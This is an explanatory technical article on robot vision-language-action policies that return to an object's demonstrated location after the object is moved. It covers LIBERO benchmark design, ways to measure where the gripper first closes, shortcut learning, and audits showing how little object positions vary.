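# Robot policies that reach for an object's demonstrated location after the object has been moved

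## Vision-language-action policies and the LIBERO benchmark

A vision-language-action policy (VLA) is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Most VLAs start as vision-language models, which learn from internet pictures and text to describe images and answer questions about them. They then learn to control a robot arm from recordings of people operating robots. The best VLAs rarely fail on tasks that match those recordings. If the requested object is moved, however, the arm often goes to the object's old location and closes the gripper there, even if the spot is empty or holds something else. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported this behaviour in all six VLAs tested.

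This failure is surprising in a VLA because the policy receives new images throughout the attempt, and vision-language models can usually locate a named object in a picture, an ability called visual grounding. A robot that replayed a stored motion with no camera would fail the same way. Most measurements of the failure come from variants of LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks that has become the standard test for VLAs.

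### Learning from demonstrations

VLAs learn mainly by imitation. A person steers a robot arm through a task while software records the camera images and the arm's movements at every step. Each recording is called a demonstration. Training then adjusts the network until it produces the same movements from the same images. For LIBERO, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) had experts steer a simulated arm with a SpaceMouse, a knob that controls motion in three dimensions.

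The simplest version, behavioural cloning, treats the whole thing as a prediction problem. Training searches for the policy π that minimises the average, over all recorded steps, of

L( π(oₜ, ℓ), aₜ )

where oₜ is the sensor reading at step t (images, sometimes joint angles), ℓ is the instruction, aₜ is the operator's movement, and L is a penalty that grows with the mismatch. In LIBERO aₜ consists of seven numbers: three shift the gripper, three rotate it and one opens or closes it. The penalty compares movements and nothing else. It has no term for the object that the operator was going for.

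### How a VLA is made

OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model, is a convenient example because its developers released the training code and weights. *OpenVLA* (2024) starts from Prismatic-7B, an existing vision-language model. A visual encoder cuts the image into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A projector converts those lists into the format that the language model, Llama 2, uses for words. Llama 2 then processes the patches and words as one sequence of tokens. A mechanism called attention passes information between tokens, so the token for "soup" can pick up information from the patches that show a soup can.

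Prismatic produces text, so to pretrain it on robot data, the developers divided the range of each movement number into 256 bins and gave each bin its own token, overwriting the 256 least-used entries in the vocabulary. They then trained the model on 970,000 recorded episodes from Open X-Embodiment, a pooled collection of more than 70 robot datasets, going through the data 27 times. Training changed every weight, including those of the visual encoder, so the encoder in the finished VLA differs somewhat from the original. In early trials on real tasks, policies with a frozen encoder averaged 46.7% success, compared with 80% for policies whose encoder was trained along with the rest.

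Fine-tuning then fits the policy to a particular robot and set of tasks with far fewer recordings, at most 500 for each group of ten LIBERO tasks. OpenVLA's developers used LoRA for this step, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

Other VLAs vary the ingredients. *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) lists PaliGemma, Qwen2.5-VL and SmolVLM among the common starting models, most of them between 2 and 4 billion parameters. Some policies output tokens, as OpenVLA does. Others output continuous numbers, and *π0* (2024) does so by flow matching. The part of the network that handles movements starts from random numbers A⁰ and pushes them in small steps toward a usable movement:

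A^(τ+δ) = A^τ + δ·v

Here τ runs from 0 to 1, δ is the step size (0.1 in the tests by Zhang and colleagues), and v is a velocity that the network predicts from the images, the instruction and the current value of A. The starting noise does not depend on the instruction, so the instruction can affect the movement only through v.

How much robot pretraining helps depends heavily on the test. On eight real-robot tasks, a version of OpenVLA trained on robot data from a single dataset succeeded 46% of the time, compared with 76% for the full model. In *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kim, Finn and Liang (2025) left out robot pretraining altogether, and the LIBERO score fell by only 5.2 points. The two comparisons use different training recipes, and one is in simulation, so the difference between their results is only suggestive, but it looks as if a policy can score well on LIBERO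 without much of the breadth that pretraining provides.

### Acting in short chunks

At test time the policy runs in a loop. At each step, according to *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025), OpenVLA receives one current image and the instruction, with no record of earlier images. It outputs a single movement, the arm makes it, and the camera takes a new image.

Most later policies predict an action chunk, a short run of future movements. The arm carries out some or all of the chunk before the policy receives new images and predicts the next one. Chunks save time because a large network is slow to run, and they can improve the movements. When Kim and colleagues changed OpenVLA to produce eight movements in one pass, average success on LIBERO rose by about 14 percentage points. They suspected this was because the motion was smoother and fewer errors accumulated.

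The main camera is fixed and covers the whole workspace, and a wrist camera mounted on the arm shows the area near the gripper. OpenVLA uses only the main camera, while OpenVLA-OFT (the version from Kim and colleagues), π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 use both. Adding the wrist camera and the robot's joint readings to OpenVLA-OFT raises its average success rate on the original benchmark only slightly, from 95.3% to 97.1%.

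Zhang and colleagues allowed 280 steps for an episode in LIBERO's Object suite. π0.5 runs five steps between queries, so it can receive new images up to 56 times in one episode. OpenVLA-OFT runs eight, so it can receive them up to 35 times. Except when the arm blocks the view, the main camera shows the object's real position while the arm moves to the wrong place.

A network can receive an image and make little use of it. Kim and colleagues observed this on a real two-armed robot, where another VLA, RDT-1B, sometimes failed to get its scoop over the bowl but poured the ingredients anyway. They attributed this to over-reliance on the robot's readings of its own joints. In the same tests, π0 often adjusted and retried a missed grasp.

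### The policies that recur

Seven policies appear repeatedly in the research on moved objects. The settings and scores below come from Zhang and colleagues, except for OpenVLA's, which come from its own paper. Success is averaged over the four LIBERO suites.

| Policy | Description | Movements predicted / run before new images | LIBERO success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 7-billion-parameter model that outputs movements as tokens | 1 / 1 | 76.5% |
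| OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA with a faster fine-tuning recipe and continuous movements | 8 / 8 | 96.8% |
| π0 | Flow-matching policy built on PaliGemma | 50 / 5 | 94.2% |
| π0-FAST | Relative of π0 that outputs compressed movement tokens | 10 / 5 | 85.5% |
| π0.5 | Successor to π0, intended for unfamiliar surroundings | 10 / 5 | 96.7% |
| SmolVLA | Small policy for inexpensive hardware | 50 / 10 | 87.3% |
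| TurboVLA | 2026 policy built for speed, with under 1 GB of graphics memory | 12 / 12 | 97.7% |

By default, SmolVLA runs all 50 movements before it receives another image, but Zhang and colleagues cut this to ten for their tests. OpenVLA-OFT's 96.8% comes from a single checkpoint that covers all four suites, whereas the 97.1% from Kim and colleagues comes from a separate policy for each suite. The name "OpenVLA" is also ambiguous. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 97% for it, which is close to OpenVLA-OFT's score and far above the 76.5% in the original paper.

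The policies also differ in pretraining. OpenVLA-OFT starts from OpenVLA, which was pretrained on 970,000 episodes, all from single-arm robots. π0 was pretrained on more robot data, including 8,000 hours from two-armed robots. The three π policies form the most useful comparison because they all start from PaliGemma and are fine-tuned on the same LIBERO demonstrations. If π0 and π0.5 behave differently when an object moves, the cause is much more likely to be their robot pretraining than the LIBERO data.

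### The LIBERO benchmark

Liu and colleagues built LIBERO for a different purpose. They wanted to study lifelong learning, in which a robot learns tasks one after another and ought not to forget the earlier ones, and they wrote 130 tasks for a simulated arm. VLA researchers mostly ignore the sequence. They fine-tune on a suite's demonstrations all at once and then test on the same suite. Four suites of ten tasks each are in common use:

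- Spatial: put a black bowl on a plate. The scene holds two identical bowls, and the instruction picks one out by its position, such as "next to the ramekin".
- Object: pick up a named grocery item and put it in a basket. The item changes from task to task.
- Goal: the objects and their arrangement stay the same while the goal changes, from opening a drawer to putting the bowl on the stove.
- Long: longer tasks with more than one stage.

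Every task comes with 50 demonstrations, which developers often clean before training. *OpenVLA*, for instance, describes replaying them all in the simulator and discarding the ones that failed, which removed 46 of 500 in the Object suite and 121 of 500 in the Long suite.

Each LIBERO task has a text file that lists the objects, the region where each one starts, and the goal as a set of logical conditions. For "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it", the conditions are that the top drawer is open and that the bowl is inside it. The simulator automatically checks these conditions as the episode runs and ends it as a success as soon as all of them hold. The success rate is the share of episodes that succeed before the step limit. Liu and colleagues used 20 test episodes per task in their own experiments, but 50 is now usual, or 500 per suite.

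The tasks in the test are the tasks in the training set. Zhou and colleagues put this formally: the instruction, the objects, the surroundings and the goal are identical, and only the distribution of starting states changes, from p to p′, with

d_TV(p, p′) ≤ ε, where ε is much smaller than 1.

The total variation distance d_TV is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for the same event, so a tiny ε means that training and test episodes start in almost the same way. Zhou and colleagues describe the shifts in object position as "almost invisible to the human eye", which is why they made a perturbed version of the benchmark.

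The instructions may also matter less than they appear to. Liu and colleagues replaced the descriptions of the Long tasks with labels such as "Task 5" and found no statistically significant change in performance. They concluded that the descriptions served mainly to distinguish the tasks. The result shows that a policy can learn these tasks without getting any meaning from the words, but it is weak evidence about how π0.5 processes language, because the experiment used a small policy that predated VLAs, in the lifelong-learning setting.

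Average LIBERO scores rose quickly, from 76.5% for OpenVLA in 2024, the best in its own comparison, to 97.1% for OpenVLA-OFT by February 2025. Averages above 95% are now normal. Diffusion Policy, a much simpler system trained from scratch on the LIBERO demonstrations, scored 92.5% on the Object suite in the same 2024 comparison, ahead of OpenVLA's 88.4%. A high score is good evidence that a policy can grasp, carry and release objects from familiar starting arrangements, but it does not show what the policy does when the arrangement changes.

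### One task from start to finish

The first task in the Object suite is "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket". The scene contains the soup can, the basket and five other groceries, including butter. In the demonstrations, the can always stands in nearly the same place, its demonstrated location.

π0.5 receives the main image, the wrist image and the instruction, and predicts ten movements. The arm makes the first five. New images arrive, the policy predicts ten more movements, and the gripper gets closer to the can. After a number of these rounds the gripper closes around it. The arm lifts the can, carries it over the basket and lets go. Once the can is in the basket the goal condition holds and the simulator records a success. π0.5 managed this in 49 of 50 episodes when Zhang and colleagues ran the original task, and SmolVLA in 41.

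The soup and the butter can be swapped before the episode begins without changing the instruction. The cans and cartons are in plain view of the main camera from the first frame. If the arm still goes to the soup's demonstrated location, the gripper closes on the butter and the soup never reaches the basket. The episode counts as a failure, just as it would if the arm found the soup but dropped it on the way.

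## What counts as reaching for the demonstrated location

A robot can fail to put the soup in the basket in many ways, and grasping the butter at the soup's old location is only one of them. To count this mistake separately, researchers need to define it by where the arm went, regardless of what happened afterwards.

An episode is a return if the gripper first closes at the requested object's demonstrated location, even though the object is no longer there. It is a reach if the gripper first closes on the requested object itself. Some episodes are neither, such as when the requested object is the soup but the gripper first closes on the ketchup at the far end of the table. Subtracting the reach rate from 100% therefore overstates the return rate. Neither term implies a particular cause for the behaviour.

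### Failures that a success rate cannot separate

All five of these episodes normally count as zero in a success rate:

| What the arm does | How it counts |
|---|---|
| Closes where the object used to be | Return |
| Closes just beside the moved object and misses it | Reach, if the requested object is the nearest one |
| Grasps a different object somewhere else | Neither |
| Grasps the right object, then puts it where the destination used to be | Reach |
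| Stalls and never closes | Neither |

A policy can score zero on different tasks for different reasons, as two tasks from LIBERO-PRO's Position test show. The test moves objects but keeps the instruction the same. Zhang and colleagues ran π0.5 for 50 episodes on each task, and it never completed either. When the instruction asked for the salad dressing, that was never the first object the robot gripped. On the other task, which asked for the black bowl on the wooden cabinet, the robot gripped the correct bowl first in all 50 episodes but failed later. Every policy they tested scored zero on the bowl task, so the scene itself may be part of the problem.

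Near misses can be very common. Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, trained policies to grasp one of five objects on a simulated table. π0.5 succeeded in 10% of episodes when each object stayed within its own region of 12 × 16 cm, and in 6% when objects could appear anywhere on the table. The two rates are close, but the gripper finished within 5 cm of the requested object in 60% of the episodes with regions and in only 16% of the fully random ones. More than half of the failures with regions were therefore near misses. (They call this measure "reach" too, but it depends on where the gripper ends up, not on where it first closes.)

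An arm can also repeat the demonstrated path when it places an object. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave π0.5 a new destination in the instruction for 30 episodes of the Spatial suite. In all 30, the arm followed the placement path from the demonstrations. Nobody had moved the destination, so this failure is closely related to the one in the table but not the same. It does show that an arm can pick up the right object and still complete the demonstrated task instead of the instructed one. Stalls and aimless movement seem rarer. Across 381 episodes with altered scenes or instructions, Chen and colleagues found 16 in which the arm failed without following any coherent path.

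A success rate can show whether a policy copes with a change, but not where the arm went when it failed. It can also hide changes in how the arm moved when it succeeded. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) compared successful episodes with and without perturbations and found that the movements differed.

### Recording where the gripper first closes

Zhang and colleagues find the first step at which the policy's gripper command changes from open to closed, and credit the close to the nearest object or fixture, such as a stove. In symbols:

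t* = the first step t at which gₜ₋₁ = open and gₜ = closed

c = the object i with the smallest distance d(x, Bᵢ) at step t*

Here g is the gripper command, x is the gripper's position and Bᵢ is the shape of object i. The episode is a reach if c is the requested object, and a return if two objects have traded places and c is the substitute. Some of the experiments used only horizontal distance and considered only the objects and the basket.

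For tasks that involve no grasp, such as pushing a plate or turning on a stove, Zhang and colleagues use the first thing the gripper touches. Four of the ten tasks in the Goal suite are of this kind. First contact is probably the weaker measure because an arm can brush against something on its way. The judging instructions in *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) treat running into another object while approaching the right one as a separate failure.

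For grasps, the crediting seems accurate. Across 30,147 reaches, the median distance between the gripper and the nearest part of the credited object was 1.6 to 2.3 cm, depending on the policy and test. The distance exceeded 15 cm in only 71 cases (0.2%). The median distances are small compared with the displacements Zhang and colleagues studied, the shortest of which was 12.9 cm in their own LIBERO-Goal scenes, for example. If an object had moved only 2 or 3 cm, it would be hard to tell whether the gripper had closed at the old location or on the object. Zhang and colleagues give no comparable figure for returns.

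The measure also assigns every gripper closure to the nearest object, even when the fingers hold nothing, so a recorded reach does not show that the robot grasped the object.

The reach rate also leaves out what happens after the first close. In one scene, Zhang and colleagues moved the bowl 22.5 cm and left its old place empty. π0.5's first close was on the bowl in only two of ten episodes, but it completed the task in five. So in at least three episodes, the arm first closed somewhere else, then tried again and succeeded. A policy that corrects itself like this is more useful than one that carries on with an empty gripper, but the reach rate does not distinguish between them.

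Other researchers measure approach differently, so their percentages are not interchangeable with reach rates. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, kept LIBERO's scenes, changed the instruction, and counted any contact between the gripper and the requested object during the episode. On their spatial tasks, π0 touched the requested object in 70.9% of episodes and the object from the original task in 37.1%. Those figures add up to 108%, so the arm must have touched both objects in at least 8% of episodes, whereas a measure based on where the gripper first closes would count only one object per episode.

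Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, counted "a committed approach or manipulation attempt" toward an object. This criterion can include an arm that heads for the right object but stalls before closing its gripper, which a measure based on the first gripper close would miss. However, it requires judgement about which approaches are committed.

### What a plotted path can show

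A plot of the gripper's path covers the whole episode, including the placing step, so it can show that an arm followed one demonstration from beginning to end or joined pieces of two. A single plot cannot show how often either happens. Zhou and colleagues described and pictured arms going to old locations, but their main results are success rates.

To count how often each kind of path occurred, Chen and colleagues had one person watch all 381 episodes and assign one of seven labels to each, such as "clearly executes the original behaviour" or "matches another demonstrated task". A second person independently labelled 117 of the episodes. The two agreed on 73.5% of these using all seven labels, and on 90.6% when the only distinction was whether the arm had followed a familiar behaviour or the changed request. Software also checked 99 Goal episodes labelled as familiar behaviour by finding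 the demonstration closest to each path. In 87 of them, that demonstration came from the task named in the human label.

That is decent evidence that the resemblance is real, but it does not show what caused it. Chen and colleagues say they use "retrieval-like" to describe a match with a demonstrated behaviour, without making a claim about the mechanism. Such labels also cover more than returns to a demonstrated location, since an arm can follow a familiar path when the instruction has changed but no object has moved.

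### Removed objects, substitutes and empty places

The definition is simplest to apply when the object stands in plain view somewhere new. Other arrangements make it harder.

If the experimenter removes the object altogether, as Zhou and colleagues did in an episode where the gripper closed on air, the task cannot succeed, so a success rate of zero is uninformative. Closing the gripper at the old location still fits the definition of a return, and it shows that the arm can make the movement without the object in view. But it is weaker evidence of a preference for the old location than it would be if the object had been moved, because the arm had no correct place to go. The policy also has no example of an arm waiting because the object is missing, since the demonstrations all show someone completing the task.

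If the object has traded places with another, a policy that reaches for the demonstrated location ends with its gripper on the substitute. These reaches are easy to count because the substitute marks the location, but it is unclear whether the arm is going to the location or to whatever object is there.

Chen and colleagues tested this by swapping two objects and then moving the substitute 10 cm from the demonstrated location. In all nine episodes, π0.5 followed the substitute to its new position and picked it up. The policy was therefore using the camera to adjust its movement, not replaying fixed coordinates, but it adjusted toward the wrong object. A strict reading of the definition excludes these episodes because the gripper closed 10 cm from the demonstrated location. Counting them as returns seems more sensible, since the arm still chose its target by the old layout and only the last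 part of the movement changed. Nine episodes with one policy are too few to establish how far the arm would follow a substitute.

Leaving the old location empty removes the ambiguity, since no substitute object can attract the arm, but it makes it harder to classify where the gripper closes. If each close is attributed to the nearest object, a return to the old location can look like a grasp of a neighbouring object. The experimenter would have to measure the gripper's distance from the old location instead. For their scenes with an empty old location, Zhang and colleagues report reaches and successes but not how often the gripper closed there. A low reach rate in those scenes is consistent with returns to the old location but doesn't show how many there were.

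### When the new place is also a demonstrated location

A correct reach also doesn't necessarily show that the policy located the object. The requested object in the Object suite always starts at one of two fixed positions, 22 cm apart. In five of the ten tasks, the Position test moves the requested object from one position to the other. The policy has already learned to reach there in other tasks, so it could reach the right object by repeating a learned movement.

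The clearest example is the cream cheese, which the test moves 22.0 cm, onto the suite's other demonstrated location. π0.5's gripper closed on it first in all 50 episodes, and the policy completed the task in 47, compared with 48 of 50 when nothing was moved. On their own, these results look like excellent visual grounding.

Zhang and colleagues also moved the cream cheese to six places that were not demonstrated locations. Three were 20 to 30 cm from its own demonstrated location, about as far as in the Position test. π0.5 reached it in six of ten episodes at one of these three, one of ten at another, and none at the third. The samples are small and the scenes differ in other ways, but the demonstrated location seems to have made the reach easier.

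Memory of the location does not fully explain why π0.5 reached the cream cheese. The same test also moves the butter, milk, BBQ sauce and tomato sauce to a location demonstrated in other tasks. π0.5 reached the butter in 25 of 50 episodes and never reached the other three. If it went to the other demonstrated location whenever the scene was unfamiliar, it would have reached all of them. Its ability to find the cream cheese in the image may well have contributed.

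An experiment with π0 shows that an arm can reach the right object by accident. With its network intact, π0 never reached a moved object in 200 episodes. Zhang and colleagues then blocked the connections that carry the instruction to the image-processing part of the network. In 72 of 200 episodes, the gripper first closed at the suite's other demonstrated location, and in 31 of those the requested object was there. Blocking these connections should make it harder for the policy to find a named object, so these 31 episodes are poor evidence of visual grounding.

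For this reason, Zhang and colleagues use two counting rules. The looser rule counts every first close on the requested object. The conservative rule leaves out reaches in tasks where the object has moved onto the other demonstrated location. This probably discards some reaches that were guided by vision, but those that remain are much harder to attribute to memory. Both rules count returns the same way. For π0.5 on the Object suite, the reach rate is 22% under the looser rule and 14% under the conservative one. The cream cheese accounts for 50 of the 110 reaches counted under the looser rule.

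The overlap comes from how the Position test moves objects. For the Object suite, LIBERO-PRO also includes a graded version that slides the requested object along one axis of the table, but *RageVLA* (2026) notes that the leaderboard does not use it.

The conservative rate also depends on which episodes are in the denominator. In the ten-task results, Zhang and colleagues exclude the five affected tasks entirely. In a smaller experiment with five tasks and 200 episodes, they don't count reaches in the two affected tasks but keep those tasks' 80 episodes in the total, so at most 120 of the 200 episodes can count as reaches. π0.5's 28 conservative reaches in that experiment are 14% of all 200 episodes, but 23% of those 120.

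## Why a remembered location is enough to pass the original benchmark

LIBERO's objects barely move between episodes, so a policy that reaches for the can of soup makes almost the same movements, and gets almost the same score, as one that reaches for the can's usual location. Training does little to favor the first policy over the second.

### Two rules that fit the same demonstrations

A simplified example in one dimension shows the problem. Suppose the operator closes a tenth of the remaining distance at each step. With the gripper at g and the can at x, the operator's movement is

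a = 0.1 (x − g)

A network can reproduce this in two ways:

object rule: a = 0.1 (x̂ − g), where x̂ is the can's position in the current image

place rule: a = 0.1 (c − g), where c is a stored number

Suppose the can is at 50 cm in every demonstration and c is 50. When the gripper is at 30 cm, the operator moves it 2 cm, and both rules give 2 cm. Both also match the operator at every other step, so the training penalty is zero for both. More demonstrations with the can at 50 cm would not change this. If someone then moves the can to 70 cm, the object rule gives 4 cm when the gripper is at 30 cm, but the place rule still gives 2 cm, and the gripper ends up empty at 50 cm.

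Small variations in the can's position across demonstrations favour the object rule only slightly. If the position varies around c with a standard deviation of σ, the place rule has an average squared error of (0.1σ)², so for σ = 1 cm its typical error is 1 mm per step. The object rule fits better, but a person steering with a SpaceMouse probably varies by more than a millimetre, so the advantage is small compared with the noise.

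To follow the place rule on ten tasks, a policy needs a stored location for each task and a way to choose among them. It can use the instruction, reaching for one location when it reads "soup" and another when it reads "butter" (an instruction shortcut). If every task has its own starting scene, the policy can use the image instead and ignore the instruction (a scene shortcut).

A trained policy can also contain something like both rules at once. Zhang and colleagues blocked the connections through which the movement-producing part of π0.5 reads the instruction directly. When an object has moved, these connections help pull the arm toward the demonstrated location. In the original scenes, π0.5 still reached the requested object in 199 of 200 episodes with these connections blocked, because the information it got from the image led to the same place.

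### Shortcut learning and causal confusion

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) described this kind of failure well before VLAs existed. It defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In its toy example, a small network was trained to tell stars from moons on images where stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same pattern, but dropped to random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned the locations. Shape, location and the number of white pixels would all have solved the original test, so no one could tell from a good score which rule the network had learned.

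Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which processes a shape the same way wherever it appears, could not have taken this shortcut. A robot policy has no such easy fix, because its output has to depend on where things are.

A related problem in imitation learning is called causal confusion, in which the learner relies on something that accompanies the expert's actions instead of what causes them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates it with a network that learns to drive from camera images. If the images include the dashboard, they show a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, which fits the recordings very well but works badly on the road. The same network drives well when the dashboard is covered.

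Testing the network on unseen demonstrations does not necessarily reveal the mistake. De Haan and colleagues cite a driving experiment in which one policy also received the car's past positions. It predicted unseen demonstrations better than the policy without them (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). When driving, however, the policy with past positions needed more than twice as many interventions (2.94 against 1.30).

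Reliance on a remembered location is in one respect harder to notice than the mistakes of a badly trained driving policy, which soon steers itself into situations that its recordings do not contain and visibly fails. A robot policy has no influence over where the soup stands at the start of an episode. In the original LIBERO test, the soup's name therefore still matches its demonstrated location, and the policy's confusion of the two stays hidden until someone moves the object. De Haan and colleagues point out that this kind of confusion does no harm while the training and test distributions are identical.

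There is still no general solution. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists several failures of this kind, including policies that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint, and notes that each has so far needed its own fix or expensive further expert queries.

### How far the objects move

LIBERO comes with 50 saved starting states for each task, and anyone can read the object positions from the files without training or running a policy. Allada, Bhatia and colleagues, in *Auditing Manipulation Benchmarks Before Training*, did this and summarised the positions with a measure they call the placement radius:

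Rₜ(o) = min over c of ( max over s in Sₜ of ‖xₒ(s) − c‖ )

Here Sₜ is the set of saved starting states for task t, xₒ(s) is the position of object o on the table in state s, and c is any point on the table. The formula finds the distance from each c to the object's farthest starting position, then takes the smallest of these distances. This is the placement radius, the radius of the smallest disc that contains all the object's starting positions.

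A placement radius R of 1 cm means that one stored point lies within 1 cm of the object in every episode. If the gripper, object and controller can together tolerate a position error of δ, and R ≤ δ, a controller with the stored point does as well as one with the true position. Allada and colleagues could not establish a value for δ, so the radii in the table measure only the opportunity for this shortcut.

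| Suite | Side of declared start region | Spread of saved positions | Mean radius | Range of radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 5.0 cm | 0.0–1.9 cm | 0.30 cm | 0.00–1.17 cm |
| Spatial | 2.0 cm | 2.9 cm | 2.15 cm | 1.49–4.49 cm |
| Goal | 2.0 cm | 3.0 cm | 1.48 cm | 0.00–2.48 cm |
| Long | 5.0 cm | 4.9 cm | 3.10 cm | 2.85–3.28 cm |

The radii are for the object that distinguishes a task from the others in its suite, such as the soup. The spread is the longer side of the box around all of that object's saved positions. It is averaged over tasks, except in the Object row, which gives the range. The zero for Goal comes from fixtures that never move, such as the stove.

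Unlike in the other suites, the saved states in the Object suite hardly use the 5 × 5 cm region that the task files declare for each target. In six of the ten tasks, the target has exactly the same stored coordinates in every saved state. The soup, for example, is at the exact centre of its region in all 50 states. The suite's targets share just two positions, with five tasks at each, so two remembered locations are enough for all ten tasks. The basket, which is the same in every task, varies in position more than the groceries do.

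Allada and colleagues consider this a defect in how the states were generated, because the other three suites do use their declared regions. Fixing it would make only a limited difference, because a 5 cm region is still small and most regions in Spatial and Goal are even smaller by design.

In *ManipScope*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found similarly small ranges in all four suites and concluded, "An object name can therefore be learned as a position." For comparison, they describe three block tasks in RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. These tasks scatter each block over a 56 × 13 cm area and turn it at random, so no single stored point would work.

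Both audits looked at the saved test states, but a policy learns from the demonstrations. Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) compared the two for the Object suite in *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*. Every test position was within 4.8 mm of a demonstrated position, and within 0.7 mm for the six targets that never move.

### A controller that uses no image

Allada and colleagues also tested whether a stored location is enough to complete a task. Their lookup controller receives only the task's number and returns the average saved positions of the target and the basket. A hand-written routine then picks up whatever is at the target's saved position and drops it at the basket's.

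On the soup task, the lookup controller succeeded in 25 of 30 episodes. The soup never moves in these states, but the basket does, which may have contributed to the five failures. Allada and colleagues then drew new positions for the soup from its declared 5 × 5 cm region, changing nothing else, and success fell to 10 of 30. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, since 17 of the paired episodes went from success to failure and only two went the other way (p = 0.0007).

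The lookup controller failed because it didn't have the soup's new position, not because the new positions were harder to reach. When Allada and colleagues gave the same routine the true position at the start of each episode, it succeeded in all 30.

The result is clear, but it covers only one task and one controller, and the new starting states are not an official part of LIBERO. As Allada and colleagues say, it also doesn't show that any trained policy works like a lookup table. The lookup controller never succeeds once its grasping point is 4 cm off, whereas a VLA receives new images as it moves and may be able to correct its reach over the last few centimetres.

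### What trained policies need for a high score

A small trained network can match the best VLAs on most of LIBERO without processing any language. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) built one with 90 million parameters, compared with 7 billion for OpenVLA. It combines a pretrained image encoder with a few simple layers that output movements, and it has no robot pretraining. Instead of an instruction, it gets a task number, which it uses to look up a list of numbers that start out random and change during training.

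| Suite | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint | Best published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 99.0% | 98.2% | 99.8% |
| Object | 100.0% | 99.4% | 100.0% |
| Goal | 98.8% | 94.8% | 99.5% |
| Long | 92.4% | 88.0% | 98.8% |

The best-checkpoint scores are somewhat inflated because Jiang, Tan and colleagues chose each checkpoint by its score on the test itself, but even the final checkpoints average 95.1%. On benchmarks with more varied scenes, the same design scores far below the best published results. It scores about 60% on RoboTwin 2.0, where the best is about 96%, and 18.8% on the kitchen benchmark RoboCasa, where the best is 79.2%.

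Like the task-label experiment by Liu and colleagues, the small network's score shows that a policy can pass LIBERO without using the meaning of the words. Such a policy can't use an object's name to find it in a new place, and its score doesn't reveal this. The network does use camera images, so its score doesn't show that a policy can pass LIBERO blind.

An explicit memory of the demonstrations also does well. *Hetero-Associative Visuomotor Memory* (Wang, 2026) describes a system that stores the movements that followed each frame of the demonstrations. At test time, the system compares the current images and instruction with the whole memory, blends the movements stored under the closest matches, and applies a small learned correction. One such memory reached 92.2% over the 40 LIBERO tasks. On the Goal suite, where all ten tasks share one layout, recall succeeded only 8% of the time until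 Wang tied each memory more closely to its instruction, which raised the figure to 94%. The instruction matters a great deal here, but only for selecting which stored movements to use.

Not every high-scoring VLA has merely memorised the test. Jiang, Tan and colleagues generated fresh starting states for LIBERO with the benchmark's own generator and ran three trained policies on them, including π0.5. Each policy's success rate changed by less than one percentage point, so these policies have not just fitted the 50 saved states per task. What else the result shows depends on how far the fresh states moved the Object suite's frozen targets. If the targets spread out over the declared regions, the policies coped with shifts that defeated the lookup controller, but if the targets did not move, the result has no bearing on them.

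Ide and colleagues moved the targets farther, by 4 to 12 cm, in all ten Object tasks. Some of the new positions might be out of reach or awkward for any policy, so they kept only the 27 of 50 task-and-position combinations in which a separate VLA succeeded at least 75% of the time. They then compared two other policies, each of which ran ten movements between images:

| Policy | Original positions | Moved positions |
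|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 98.2% | 89.5% |
| X-VLA | 97.8% | 22.1% |

π0.5 and X-VLA look equally good on the original benchmark. The success rates don't show where X-VLA's arm went when it failed, but they do show that the standard score can hide large differences between policies. Zhou and colleagues concluded that high LIBERO scores "primarily reflect rote memorization", which is hard to reconcile with π0.5's 89.5% success rate, at least for displacements up to 12 cm. Jiang, Tan and colleagues make the more careful claim that a high score alone is not evidence of general ability, and that a capable policy would get a high score too.

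A policy can also lose its ability to handle moved objects during training without any change in its standard score. Ide and colleagues trained π0.5 further on scripted demonstrations of three Object tasks, none of which began with the target at a moved position. On one task, success at the original positions stayed at 100.0%, while success at the moved positions fell from 93.3% to 34.7%. Further training on LIBERO's own human demonstrations reduced success less, by an average of 6.6 points at the moved positions and 0.9 points at the original ones. These losses would be expected if the training penalty barely distinguishes between the object rule (reach for the object) and the place rule (reach for its demonstrated location), because nothing in the new data would preserve the object rule.

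### Larger datasets have the same weakness

Pretraining on many robot datasets may not solve the problem, even though objects stand in different places in different laboratories. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue that pooling datasets creates its own shortcuts. They examined 27 datasets from Open X-Embodiment and found that each has far less visual variety than ordinary image datasets, and that the datasets hardly overlap. A policy can then tell from the background or camera angle which dataset a scene resembles, and perform a task from that dataset. In one simulated scene, three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment were told to put a spoon on a towel, but all three reached for a Coke can.

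Xing and colleagues put the argument into a formula. Take two datasets of equal weight that share no camera viewpoints and no object positions, and suppose that viewpoint and position are independent within each. Across the pooled data, the link between viewpoint and position is

Ī = 4 / (C + 4)

where Ī is the normalised mutual information, which runs from 0 (no link) to 1 (each factor reveals the other), and C is the total entropy, in bits, of both factors within both datasets. If each dataset has one viewpoint and one position, C is 0 and Ī is 1, so the viewpoint gives the position away. With four equally common viewpoints and four equally common positions in each dataset, C is 8 and Ī falls to a third. A second result shows that overlap between the datasets lowers the maximum possible link, down to zero when they overlap completely.

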